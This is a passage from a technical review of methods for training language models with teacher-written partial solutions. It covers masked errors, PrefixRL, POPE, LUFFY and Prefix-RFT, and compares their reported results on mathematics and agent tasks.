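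Other researchers mask the wrong opening but try to get the correction from the policy itself. This addresses the earlier worry that a teacher may begin a plan the policy can't carry out. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), the target is a newly sampled continuation that recovers from the policy's own error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) adds hints for agents that work across several computer applications. The first hint names the wrong step, the second adds the observation that conflicts with it, and the third identifies the affected rows of data. The base model gets eight attempts with each hint, and the teacher gets one attempt only if all 24 fail. The first continuation that a checker accepts is checked again for information that could only have come from the hint, and then becomes the target.

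*Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts an artificial mistake (a wrong but permitted tool call) and its correction before one of an expert's steps, then trains on that step. The right action is the same as it would have been without the mistake, so the policy learns more to ignore an error in its history than to repair the damage. Developers use a related method to train models to recover from answers that begin harmfully, where the model often only needs to stop.

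### Why the results disagree

Filtering by final success can't explain the disagreement. Lauffer et al. and Chen et al. both kept only successful samples, and every solution in the synthetic mathematics eventually reached the right answer. Yet the mask mattered greatly in one case and hardly at all in others.

Model size fits the pattern better, since the largest effect appeared in the largest model. But the two runs by Lauffer and colleagues also differed in teacher, data mixture, benchmark and batch size. The LoRA results show that unmasked errors can harm a small model too, if training can change only a limited number of parameters. A comparison that varied only the size of the policy would test the effect of size better than the two existing runs do.

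The kind of error seems at least as important. Ye and colleagues spread their errors at random over many wrong steps, so no single error became the most likely choice. A real policy mostly makes mistakes it was already likely to make. If a software agent opens the wrong file in 60 percent of its attempts, training it to imitate those attempts keeps that action the most likely one, and an agent that always picks its most likely action will open the wrong file every time.

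Marking errors clearly probably helps too. In the synthetic solutions, a marker immediately follows every mistake, and in the samples by Chen and colleagues, the next turn explains what went wrong. The software samples may contain up to 30 unproductive turns with no sign that they were a mistake. A policy that learns to make a marked mistake also learns to withdraw it at once, but it may use up much of its time before recovering from an unmarked one.

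Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that the marker has to be accurate. They created easy-to-generate "errors" by inserting the beginning of a later sentence from the same solution, which was sometimes a valid next step. At an insertion rate of 0.1, this raised average accuracy to 95.5 percent, but at 0.5 accuracy fell to 74.6 percent. Masking the inserted text didn't help, and accuracy was 73.1 percent. The marker probably caused the drop by teaching the model to abandon correct steps.

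Mistakes also do less harm in the synthetic problems. When the model names a quantity too early, it withdraws it and continues with nothing lost. A software agent may have edited the wrong file or filled its limited context with irrelevant code, so even a good correction leaves it worse off than if it had avoided the mistake.

No experiment has varied the marking of errors while holding the model and task fixed, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. In the 32-billion-parameter run, leaving the policy's turns unmasked lowered the score by 8.2 points, while the clearest harm from masking appeared on a single set of 140 household tasks. Masking is therefore the safer default for a developer when the policy's mistakes are typical of it and nothing in the text marks them as mistakes.

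## Reinforcement learning from teacher-written openings that are not trained on

A developer can also have the teacher write the opening, mask it from the loss, and use reinforcement learning to train only what the policy writes afterwards. If the policy had separate parameters for each context, it would still open with A only once in a thousand attempts. Yet two methods from early 2026, PrefixRL and POPE, train this way and improve success on problems given without an opening. Their developers explain the improvement differently.

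### Reverse curricula

The idea of starting an attempt partway through predates its use with language models. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a robot from starting positions close to its goal, then from ones further and further away. It finds new starting positions by taking short random walks from earlier ones where the robot earned some reward but still needed practice.

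*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) applies the idea to a difficult video game. Each attempt starts from a point in a recorded game, and the starting point gradually moves from the end of the recording towards the beginning. Earlier researchers had started attempts from recorded states without gradually moving the starting point back. The 2018 paper reports that this gradual movement was vital for getting any benefit from the recording. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) gives each recording its own starting point and moves that point back after repeated successes.

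A policy that starts only from recorded states encounters only the starting situations in the recordings, so *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) mixes recorded starts with ordinary ones. According to the survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), methods that start from recorded states also typically need a simulator that a program can set to any state. Setting the state is easy in a mathematics problem, because the state is the text so far and a developer can paste in any opening.

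Moving the start back works best when each step adds a choice that the policy often gets right. In the running example, the last step leaves the policy to choose A by itself, and success drops from one in two to one in 2,000. Real problems can have similar drops. *KnowRL* (2026) reports that success jumps once a hint contains one critical piece of knowledge, much as accuracy jumped in PrefixRL's tests when the opening reached a key lemma. PrefixRL and POPE keep the same few openings for each problem throughout training instead of moving the start back gradually, so the policy has to learn to solve the problem without an opening in some other way.

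### How PrefixRL works

Setlur and colleagues began with 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model of 8 billion parameters had failed in all of 512 attempts. They had already trained this model to write long reasoning. The model kept trying each problem until it produced one correct answer. A program cut that answer at three random points, each between 40 and 80 percent of the way through, and attached each resulting opening to a separate copy of the problem. Some openings ran to 12,000 tokens or more. The training set contained these 3,000 problems with openings and the 1,000 originals. In each update, the policy wrote eight answers to every problem in the batch, with the openings masked so that it did not train on them.

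After training with PrefixRL, the Llama model's accuracy on the bare training problems was about 45 points higher than with the strongest alternative, which first imitated the correct answers and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods had the same computing budget, including the computation used to find the correct answers. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage was about 30 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, PrefixRL raised the Llama model's accuracy from 38.2 to 61.3 percent.

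Openings from another model also worked. Qwen's openings helped Llama about as much as Llama's own did, though Llama's openings were less useful to Qwen. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's partial answers contain better intermediate steps.

These runs also rewarded success on the bare problems, so they don't isolate the effect of the openings.

### Training without any bare problems

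To isolate that effect, Setlur and colleagues removed the bare problems from training. They trained only on openings within a chosen range of lengths, then tested the policy with openings of every length and with no opening at all. When the range included fairly short openings, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then with shorter openings, and eventually on bare problems. They call this back-generalization.

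When all the openings were very long, transfer was slower, and a gain on bare problems took as many as 800 updates to appear. With long openings from Qwen, the Llama model improved little on bare problems even after 800 updates. A policy that starts near the end of a solution practises finishing calculations and checking answers but gets little experience of choosing an approach.

**Changes of strategy.** Setlur and colleagues tested whether the policy had only learned to reproduce the openings it read. They trained on two problems separately, each with openings from a single correct answer, and searched the policy's text for words that indicated particular strategies. For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a list of numbers can describe how many connections each point in a network has. At the start of training, the policy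 mentioned the theorem in close to 90 percent of its continuations. That share fell steadily, although the openings stayed the same. References to Dirichlet's theorem, which at first appeared in fewer than 2 percent of answers, became more common.

When given the bare problem, which it never saw in training, the policy showed the same shift in the early part of its answers. On the other problem, fewer than a tenth of the openings contained the tracked word, yet its frequency in unassisted answers rose and fell with its frequency in assisted ones. The policy was therefore learning from the results of its own continuations and applying what it learned to the start of its answers.

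This is the most direct evidence that masked training can change how a policy begins, but it comes from only two problems and relies on a keyword search, which can't distinguish using a theorem from mentioning it. The new strategy also already appeared occasionally. At a rate of 2 percent, about 15 percent of groups of eight answers would contain it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen it once some of those answers succeeded. A in the running example appears in fewer than 1 percent of such groups.

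Another experiment replaced the opening with a different but related problem and its full solution. The policy trained on answering a problem about a sports league, which was to find how many games between two divisions would let every team play the same number. Its context contained a solved problem about friendships, which was to find under what conditions a group of 300 people could add friendships until everyone had exactly $k$ friends. Both problems concern the number of connections at each point in a network.

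When tested afterwards on each problem alone, the model reached a pass@4 of 63 percent on the league problem and 60 percent on the friendship problem, which had appeared in its context during training but which it never had to answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem reached only 18 percent on that problem and transferred little to the friendship problem. If the four attempts are independent, the league results correspond to success rates per attempt of about 22 percent after training with the friendship problem in context and 5 percent after training without it. Training with an unrelated geometry problem in context gave no similar benefit.

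The policy hadn't memorised the solution it was shown. That text remained very unlikely under the trained policy, which solved the friendship problem in different words. It is less clear how hard the problems were before training, because the main text puts pass@32 below 1 percent for all of them, whereas the appendix lists pass@16 values between 0.063 and 0.119. If those are fractions, the model could already solve each problem at least once in 6 to 12 percent of groups of 16 attempts. Training would still have produced a large gain, but the problems would have been much easier for the model at the start than the main text suggests.

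### How POPE works

To choose each opening for POPE, Qu and colleagues cut a trusted solution at evenly spaced points and keep the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they choose a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution and an instruction to study the steps provided and continue from there. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance.

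The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, and the problem set contained 256 problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows its accuracy on those problems and on HMMT 2025, a separate competition.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
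| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of openings and successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain in pass@1 on the hard problems. It can make progress because the base model already solves some of them occasionally. The base model's average success rate is 0.57 percent, or about one in 175 attempts, and a problem with that rate would pass a filter requiring 128 straight failures nearly half the time. POPE's advantage is clearer at 16 attempts, where it solves about 25 more of the 256 problems than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

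Guidance helped most when training also included easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training improves performance on problems where the model already earns rewards, at the expense of those where it doesn't. In an experiment with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one, while adding a guided version of the hard problem sped it up.

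Qu and colleagues tested three ways of encouraging the policy to explore by itself, and none replaced the guidance. Rewarding higher entropy and loosening the clipping limit made the policy's choices more random without making more problems solvable. Directly optimising pass@k reduced the number of problems solved.

To test the mechanism, Qu and colleagues then changed the instruction so that the policy still had to use the partial solution but could not repeat, paraphrase or refer to any of it. After this training, the policy solved more problems with guidance and fewer without it.

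For one problem, the paper compares the answers that the trained policies gave without guidance. The guidance had included a sequence of rapidly shrinking numbers as an extreme case of an inequality. The policy trained with the original instruction looked for extreme cases and repeating patterns, though it didn't use that sequence. The policy trained with the changed instruction tried setting all the numbers equal and then turned to standard inequalities. Training with the original instruction had apparently taught the policy the general idea of the opening but not its exact wording.

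### Why the training transfers

To explain transfer from guided to unassisted attempts, Qu and colleagues argue that guidance brings the policy into situations from which it can learn to finish, so an unassisted attempt only has to reach one of them. This would help little if the policy almost never reached one alone, so they add that reasoning models often check their work, abandon an approach and return to the beginning of the problem. When a guided attempt does this and succeeds, the policy earns a reward for text similar to what it might write without guidance.

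Setlur and colleagues emphasise shared parameters. They argue that the policy represents similar problems and partial solutions in similar ways, so training it on what follows an opening also changes how it behaves when given only the problem. As evidence, they cite changes in the strategies it uses on problems without openings, which could not occur if it used separate parameters for the two cases.

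The two accounts overlap. When a policy backtracks to the beginning during a guided attempt, the guidance is still in its context. If the policy had separate parameters for guided and bare problems, what it learned there would never affect the bare problem, so the backtracking account also needs shared parameters, as Qu and colleagues recognise. Setlur and colleagues speculate that backtracking brings the policy into internal states close to those it encounters on the bare problem. The accounts still differ on how much of the transfer requires backtracking.

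If backtracking is necessary, transfer should disappear when no successful continuation backtracks, and it should be weak in models that write short answers and rarely reconsider them. If similar internal representations are enough, transfer should still occur in both cases and depend mainly on how closely the continuation's reasoning resembles the reasoning needed to solve the problem without the opening.

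POPE's result with the changed instruction supports a role for backtracking, but that instruction forbids summaries of the guidance as well as later returns to it, so the result doesn't show which of them matters. Summaries could matter because they consist of the policy's own tokens, which a successful answer makes more likely. In the running example, the teacher's A would be masked, but under the original instruction the policy could write A again in its own words and receive credit for it. Since POPE places the guidance in the prompt, this summary would come at the start of the policy's answer, where an unassisted policy has to choose its approach.

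A cleaner experiment would train only on problems with openings and label three parts of each successful continuation: restatements of the opening, returns to the start of the problem, and new steps. Three runs would each apply the loss to just one of these parts, with equal numbers of tokens. Researchers would then measure how likely the policy is to write the key step on a problem without an opening. A rise after training on new steps alone would show that the policy doesn't need credit for returning to the start. A further run, using only continuations that never return to the start, would test whether the returns are needed at all.

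Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Well Begun, Half Done*. They took the first 15 percent of correct and incorrect answers from several reasoning models and had the models continue from each eight times. Accuracy fell by as much as 27.5 percent after openings from incorrect answers and rose by as much as 20.2 percent after openings from correct ones. Adding "wait" and "however" to openings from incorrect answers recovered at most 9.2 percent. So a model that writes that it is reconsidering may still be far from the state it was in when it first read the problem. This counts against the backtracking account only if it also holds after a good opening, which Sun and colleagues didn't test.

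Sun and colleagues also reversed the mask, training models on only the first part of their own answers, increasing from 15 to 35 percent. They scored each opening by how often several continuations from it succeeded. This improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 18 percent over methods such as ordinary reinforcement learning on whole answers. If the choice of opening matters that much, a method that improved only the later parts of answers would have limited value on problems given without an opening.

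### A rerun with adjustable openings

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, reran PrefixRL on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, using openings from another model's solutions. On 1,000 new mathematics problems without openings, accuracy was 36.2 percent after PrefixRL, compared with 30.1 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation and 22.8 percent before training. Both post-training figures are averages over three runs. Setlur and colleagues' original result also favored PrefixRL, but by 45 points rather than 6. They measured accuracy on the training problems, and used a larger model and much longer training.

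Beliaev's own method adjusts the openings as the policy improves. Every ten updates, a program measures the share of successful attempts and changes the typical length of the openings to bring that share towards 50 percent. With advantages of the form $r-\bar r$, the total positive advantage in a group of $G$ answers with success rate $p$ is

$$Gp(1-p)$$

which is highest when half the answers succeed. Harder problems get somewhat longer openings, and in the last fifth of training all openings shrink to nothing. This method reached 48.2 percent. Fixed openings that a schedule removed towards the end reached only 38.7 percent in a single run, so most of the difference seems to come from adjusting the length throughout training.

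Beliaev offers three reasons for the transfer. The policy learns only from its own tokens, it practises skills that a complete solution also needs, and the openings become shorter as it improves. Shortening the openings resembles a reverse curriculum and would narrow the gap between continuing an opening and solving a problem without one. None of the three reasons alone explains how the policy learns to choose a rare approach.

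Without help and on its first try, the trained policy also solved about 17 percent of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The openings may not have been needed for all of them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning without foreign text can also solve problems that a pretrained model rarely solves even with many more attempts, and that these gains emerge late in training. A fair test of the openings would measure how many of the same problems a model solves after ordinary reinforcement learning of similar length. Beliaev hasn't released the training code, which makes the result harder to check.

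### Dependence on the opening

A policy that always trains with teacher-written openings may do well only when it is given them. In the clearest example, POPE's changed instruction raised success with the openings but lowered success without them. Better performance on the training prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well the policy will perform without the openings.

Removing the help gradually seems to reduce this problem. When Beliaev left out the final stage, which shrinks all openings to nothing, unassisted accuracy was 44.8 percent instead of 48.2. That comparison understates the effect of constant help, because the program was already shortening the openings as the policy improved.

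*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compared models trained with permanent hints to models whose hints were gradually removed during training. When tested without hints, the permanent-hint models averaged 60.8, which was 1.8 points below the 62.6 averaged by the others. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence, arguing that dependent models would do worse once the hints were gone. But the gap fits mild dependence, although it doesn't show that permanent hints are worse than none.

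In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the policy first attempts each problem alone and receives a worked explanation only if it fails. A checker selects successful assisted answers, and the policy then learns to give them from the problem alone. This extra training step deals directly with the missing opening. The policy also coped better with shuffled, unreliable explanations than one that had received an explanation for every problem.

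Other papers change the kind of help the policy receives. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) recommends general advice that reveals no part of the solution, so the policy writes every step. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for problems on which every attempt failed. The method favours hints that lead to both successes and failures, because when every attempt succeeds, every answer has an advantage of zero, just as when every attempt fails.

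### Results outside mathematics

Masked openings did less well in *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on agents. A teacher first completed tasks in three simulated environments, which involved crafting items, following instructions in a grid of rooms, and doing household chores. A program replayed the teacher's actions up to a chosen turn, then a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters took over. The training data included each task without an opening, plus up to three openings from each teacher attempt. The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts per task, all started from the beginning of the task.

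| Training | Crafting | Grid of rooms | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 93.5% | 63.6% |
| Masked openings | 66.3% | 92.9% | 52.6% |
| Openings also trained on | 81.6% | 94.3% | 70.3% |

With the teacher's opening masked, the policy did about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning in two environments and 11 points worse in the third. Training on the opening too raised the score in all three. On the crafting tasks, where masking the opening and training on it used the same data and computing budget, the difference was 15 points.

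The untrained policy already succeeded on these tasks often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to make progress, whereas PrefixRL and POPE were designed for tasks where success is too rare for that. The policy therefore mostly didn't need the openings, which also used up training attempts in which it could have practiced the first few turns.

The environments may also make transfer harder. In a mathematics problem, a policy can abandon an approach and start again within the same answer, but a household agent that has followed a teacher into the kitchen and picked up a pan can't undo those actions by writing that it will reconsider. This fits the backtracking account, but the experiment also differs from the mathematical ones in model, teacher and task, and most of the results come from single runs.

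Evidence from a vision-language model is more favourable, though the gains are small. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) says that without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6 percent of about 8,000 problems. Using partial solutions during reinforcement learning raised its average on OpenCompass, a collection of benchmarks, from 79.4 to 80.1.

The strongest positive results come from mathematics, in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem had a known answer that a program could check, and each opening came from an existing solution. Qu and colleagues expect a short opening not to be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because the model then can't continue successfully even from a good start. On open-ended tasks such as writing advice, a flawed judge might also reward a poor continuation of a good opening, and the model could then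 apply what it wrongly learned when it attempts the task without an opening.

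## Reinforcement learning that also trains on the teacher's tokens

When the teacher's opening is masked from the loss, the policy trains only on the tokens it writes afterwards, so it can learn to open differently only as an indirect effect of that training. LUFFY and Prefix-RFT also train on the teacher's tokens, and they set the size of the update by comparing rewards within a group of responses. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, both did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, while masked openings brought no improvement. But on much harder problems, Setlur and colleagues found that masked openings did better than LUFFY.

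### Whole answers from a teacher

LUFFY puts one complete answer by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, into a group with seven answers by the policy. Yan and colleagues trained on about 45,000 mathematics problems and kept only teacher answers that were correct and no longer than 8,192 tokens, so the teacher's answer always gets a reward of 1. By the earlier formula for mixed groups, its advantage is 0.875 if all seven of the policy's attempts fail, 0.375 if four succeed and zero if all seven succeed. The policy imitates the teacher most strongly on problems it can't solve and stops when all its attempts succeed. The advantage is never negative, so training can't discourage the teacher's approach, even when it suits the policy badly.

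The first version of the method used plain likelihood ratios, which mostly strengthen the teacher's tokens that already have high probability under the policy. This reinforced the policy's existing tendencies, so it explored less in its own attempts. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off. The final average over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.4, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning without the teacher.

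Shaping the ratios to give rare tokens more weight raised the average to 47.8. Yan and colleagues then stopped clipping the policy's own tokens, which raised it to 50.1. They explain that the teacher's text pulls the policy away from its earlier behaviour, so its updates reach the clipping limit more often. Neither change helped ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the teacher's answers. Shaping alone lowered its average to 42.0, and removing the clip gave 44.9. They chose the shaping constant from five values by its accuracy in the same evaluation, so the 50.1 may be slightly too high.

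With shaping, the policy's entropy stayed well above that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which was close to zero after about 200 updates. Training on the teacher's tokens also made the policy write more like the teacher, even when it wrote the whole answer itself. Yan and colleagues measured the overlap with DeepSeek-R1's answers on 1,000 held-out samples using BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared word sequences. LUFFY's answers scored 44.8, compared with 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 57.5 after supervised fine-tuning.

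The teacher's answers mattered most when the policy rarely succeeded on its own. On a set of about 25,000 harder problems, the reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

### Openings that share the credit

Prefix-RFT starts one of the eight attempts in each group with a teacher's opening and credits that opening with the outcome of the whole attempt, so the opening gains credit only if the policy can use it.

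Prefix-RFT addresses the earlier problem of the elegant proof that the policy can't finish. Suppose the policy succeeds 40 percent of the time when it takes the plain route on its own, but only 10 percent of the time when it continues from the teacher's elegant opening. In Prefix-RFT, the average advantage of that opening is $\tfrac{7}{8}(0.1-0.4)\approx-0.26$, so training discourages it. In LUFFY, the teacher has already finished the proof, so the average advantage is $\tfrac{7}{8}(1-0.4)\approx 0.53$ and training pushes the policy towards the elegant solution.

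A policy can complete almost any solution that is 95 percent written, so this test is less informative when the opening is long. Prefix-RFT begins with openings that reveal 95 percent of the teacher's answer. For each attempt, it draws the share to reveal from a range. The top of the range stays at 95 percent while the bottom falls from 95 to 5 percent over 500 updates, so the average opening shrinks from 95 to 50 percent of the answer. Early training is close to imitation, and the outcome of the policy's own continuation counts for more later.

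Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this schedule. First, if lengths varied over the full range from the start, training would cover the beginnings of solutions far more often than the endings, which contain the conclusions. Second, starting with long openings follows the usual order of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Drawing lengths evenly from 5 to 95 percent throughout training scored lower than the schedule, but still higher than supervised fine-tuning alone or reinforcement learning alone.

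The push on the teacher's tokens also weakens without any schedule. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attempts that began with an opening from the teacher were succeeding almost every time within the first 100 updates. As the unaided attempts caught up, the advantage of the opening shrank.

**Choosing which tokens to train.** The entropy filter described earlier keeps only the fifth of the opening's tokens with the highest entropy. Without it, the policy's gradients were about twice as large as when the opening was masked. Huang and colleagues sorted the openings' tokens by entropy and counted how often the policy's first choice matched the teacher's token.

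| Positions in the opening | Average entropy | First choice matches the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-entropy fifth | 0.0035 | 99.9% |
| Middle three fifths | 0.63 | 79.7% |
| Highest-entropy fifth | 3.19 | 29.8% |

There is almost nothing to learn in the lowest fifth. By these figures, the filter keeps a fifth of all tokens but slightly more than half of those where the policy would have preferred a different token.

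The filter still drops confident disagreements such as A in the running example. Those in the lowest fifth amount to about one token in 5,000, so a long opening might contain only one. That token could be a quirk of wording or the step the solution depends on, and entropy can't distinguish the two.

Huang and colleagues compared several filters over 300 updates. When they trained on the top 80 percent of tokens, the policy soon copied the length of the teacher's answers instead of getting better at the problems. Training on a random fifth only delayed this, and training on the lowest-entropy fifth did worst.

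### Eight ways of using one dataset

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with others, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same DeepSeek-R1 answers. The table gives each method's average score on the six mathematics benchmarks and its average on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
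| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Both losses together | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| UFT | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| ReLIFT | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |

UFT also joins a teacher's opening to the policy's continuation, but it trains the policy to imitate the opening with a fixed weight of 0.001, whether or not the continuation reaches a correct answer. At this weight, a rare token like A would take about a thousand times as long to become likely as under plain imitation, if training takes simple gradient steps. Huang and colleagues note that UFT's experiments mainly used smaller models and simpler demonstrations.

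ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning instead of splicing, and fine-tunes only on problems that reinforcement learning fails to solve. This uses less of the teacher's text, but it requires tracking which problems are hard and managing the switches between phases.

Adding the supervised fine-tuning loss to the reinforcement learning loss gave the worst mathematics score after training, which fits the concern that imitation gradients overwhelm the reinforcement learning gradients. Early in training, the gradient norm was 5.31 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.18 for reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues found that the combined method produced answers even longer than the teacher's.

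Outside mathematics, LUFFY and Prefix-RFT were barely ahead of reinforcement learning alone, but further ahead of the methods that began with or relied on full imitation, which lost ten points or more. The pattern was similar in a small programming test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Prefix-RFT beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.5 to 4 points on three benchmarks, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

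Huang and colleagues also gave each model 2,048 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The base model, the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone and the LUFFY policy each solved 21 at least once, and the Prefix-RFT policy solved 23, only two more. LUFFY's higher entropy didn't help it solve more problems on this test.

To check the difference between the top two methods, Huang and colleagues ran the trained models through the benchmarks five times. The averages were 49.2 for LUFFY and 51.5 for Prefix-RFT, so luck in sampling answers doesn't explain the gap. Luck in training could still explain it, because they tested only one trained model per method.

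The four simpler baselines, from reinforcement learning alone to the two stages in sequence, have exactly the same scores in both papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that bugs affected LUFFY's supervised baselines, which later work had adopted, and concludes that the two stages in sequence work better than mixed-policy methods. LUFFY led the sequential baseline by 1.9 points and Prefix-RFT led it by 3.6, so a modest upward correction to that baseline's score of 48.2 could erase both leads. The lead over reinforcement learning alone doesn't depend on a supervised baseline.

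The same audit found a different weakness in the evaluation of another mixed method. The supervised baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods did, which weakened the baseline and made the method's gain look larger. The paper also describes HPT, which imitates the teacher when every attempt in a group fails and uses ordinary reinforcement learning otherwise. In HPT's own tests, imitating the teacher's text worked at least as well as off-policy reinforcement learning on it. If that holds generally, likelihood ratios may add little to a rule that decides when to imitate.

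### The same openings, masked and trained

Huang and colleagues also kept the splice and varied only whether they masked the teacher's tokens or trained on them. This is the most direct comparison of masking and training in this line of work.

| Treatment of the teacher's opening | Mathematics |
|---|---|
| No opening | 45.5 |
| Masked | 45.4 |
| Every token trained | 45.7 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | 45.5 |
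| Highest-entropy fifth trained | 51.8 |
| Masked, with all eight attempts starting from it | 33.8 |

For the fixed weight, the paper prints an average of 43.8, but the six scores in its row average 45.5.

Masking the teacher's opening, training on all of it, and imitating it weakly each gave about the same result as reinforcement learning alone. The teacher's text helped only with the entropy filter. When Huang and colleagues applied the filter to the policy's own tokens in ordinary reinforcement learning, the score was 43.8, so the filter isn't a general improvement.

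They attribute the failure of full training to the size of the teacher's gradients, but their measurements only partly support this. The highest-entropy fifth of the opening's tokens supplies 78 percent of the opening's contribution to the gradient. Adding the other four fifths increases that contribution by less than a third but removes nearly all the benefit. The kind of token therefore seems to matter more than the total size of the gradient contribution, unless the difference between these runs is partly due to chance.

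The policy in the last row never practised on problems without guidance, and it scored far lower than a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between guided training and unguided testing. The score is still well above the untrained model's 19.0, so some of what the policy learned carried over to unguided problems, though part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

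### Hard problems, where masking did better

Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with baselines that included LUFFY and importance-weighted reinforcement learning. They reproduced LUFFY with one teacher answer and seven of the policy's own, as in the original, and tried three values of the shaping constant. PrefixRL beat the baselines by more than 10 points on three held-out mathematics competitions and benchmarks, and the gap generally widened with more attempts per problem.

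The importance-weighted baseline used the stored correct answer only when all of the policy's own attempts at a problem had failed. It weighted each token by its likelihood ratio times the estimated chance that the base model would solve the problem, and some weights were around one thousandth. The gradient norm stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning for a while, then spiked, and the training reward collapsed. The printed formula sets a lower limit of 0.01 on each ratio, but the text describes an upper limit, so it isn't clear how heavily this baseline weighted the rarest tokens.

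PrefixRL's gradients were larger on average than those of this baseline and of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they varied less. Setlur and colleagues attribute the larger average to the openings, which put the policy in positions where some attempts succeed and others fail. The variance was lower partly because the policy wrote shorter text. With three problems that had openings for every one that didn't, it wrote less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

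A third baseline first imitated the correct answers and then used reinforcement learning. Imitation sharply reduced the policy's entropy, which later fell as low as 0.01. Pass@64 began to drop after about 100 updates. PrefixRL kept most of its policy's entropy.

Neither measurement explains why LUFFY lost, because the gradient comparison tested importance weighting without LUFFY's shaping, and the entropy comparison tested imitation before reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues had found that LUFFY keeps entropy higher than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Testing the explanation would require recording both quantities for LUFFY on these hard problems.

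### Why the two comparisons disagree

The policies had different things to learn. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's long style of reasoning, so the teacher's tokens could teach it a way of working that helps on nearly every problem. Setlur and colleagues had taught their Llama model to reason at length before any reinforcement learning, but it lacked a successful approach to particular problems.

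An experiment on the amount of teacher text supports this reading. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Prefix-RFT reached an average of 41.1 using the full set of demonstrations and 37.6 using about 450 of them, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone. A few hundred solutions can show a style of reasoning, but they can't contain the missing step for tens of thousands of problems. The quality of the teacher also mattered little, as demonstrations from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters gave an average of 39.8.

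Difficulty also affects how useful a masked opening is. Many of the problems in the Qwen experiments were within reach of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy could often find a good opening by itself. Huang and colleagues gave an opening to one attempt in eight, and it was often most of a solution long. PrefixRL gave openings to three in every four problems and cut them off 40 to 80 percent of the way through the solution. Setlur and colleagues found that very long openings transfer slowly to problems without an opening, so the masked run by Huang and colleagues was not a close replication of PrefixRL.

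The source of the foreign text also differs. LUFFY's design assumes a better teacher, and DeepSeek-R1 was a much stronger model than the policies it taught. Setlur and colleagues took their answers mainly from the base model, which had sampled each token from its own probabilities and happened to succeed. Imitating such an answer can teach the policy a rare combination of its own choices, but it doesn't give the policy a better model to copy.

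Yan and colleagues report that training took 77 hours on eight GPUs with LUFFY and 130 hours with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Extending LUFFY to 130 hours raised its mathematics average only from 50.1 to 50.4. These figures leave out the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, which came from an existing public dataset. Setlur and colleagues added the computation used to find each correct answer to PrefixRL's total. They counted about 2 operations per parameter for every token sampled and 6 for every token used in training.

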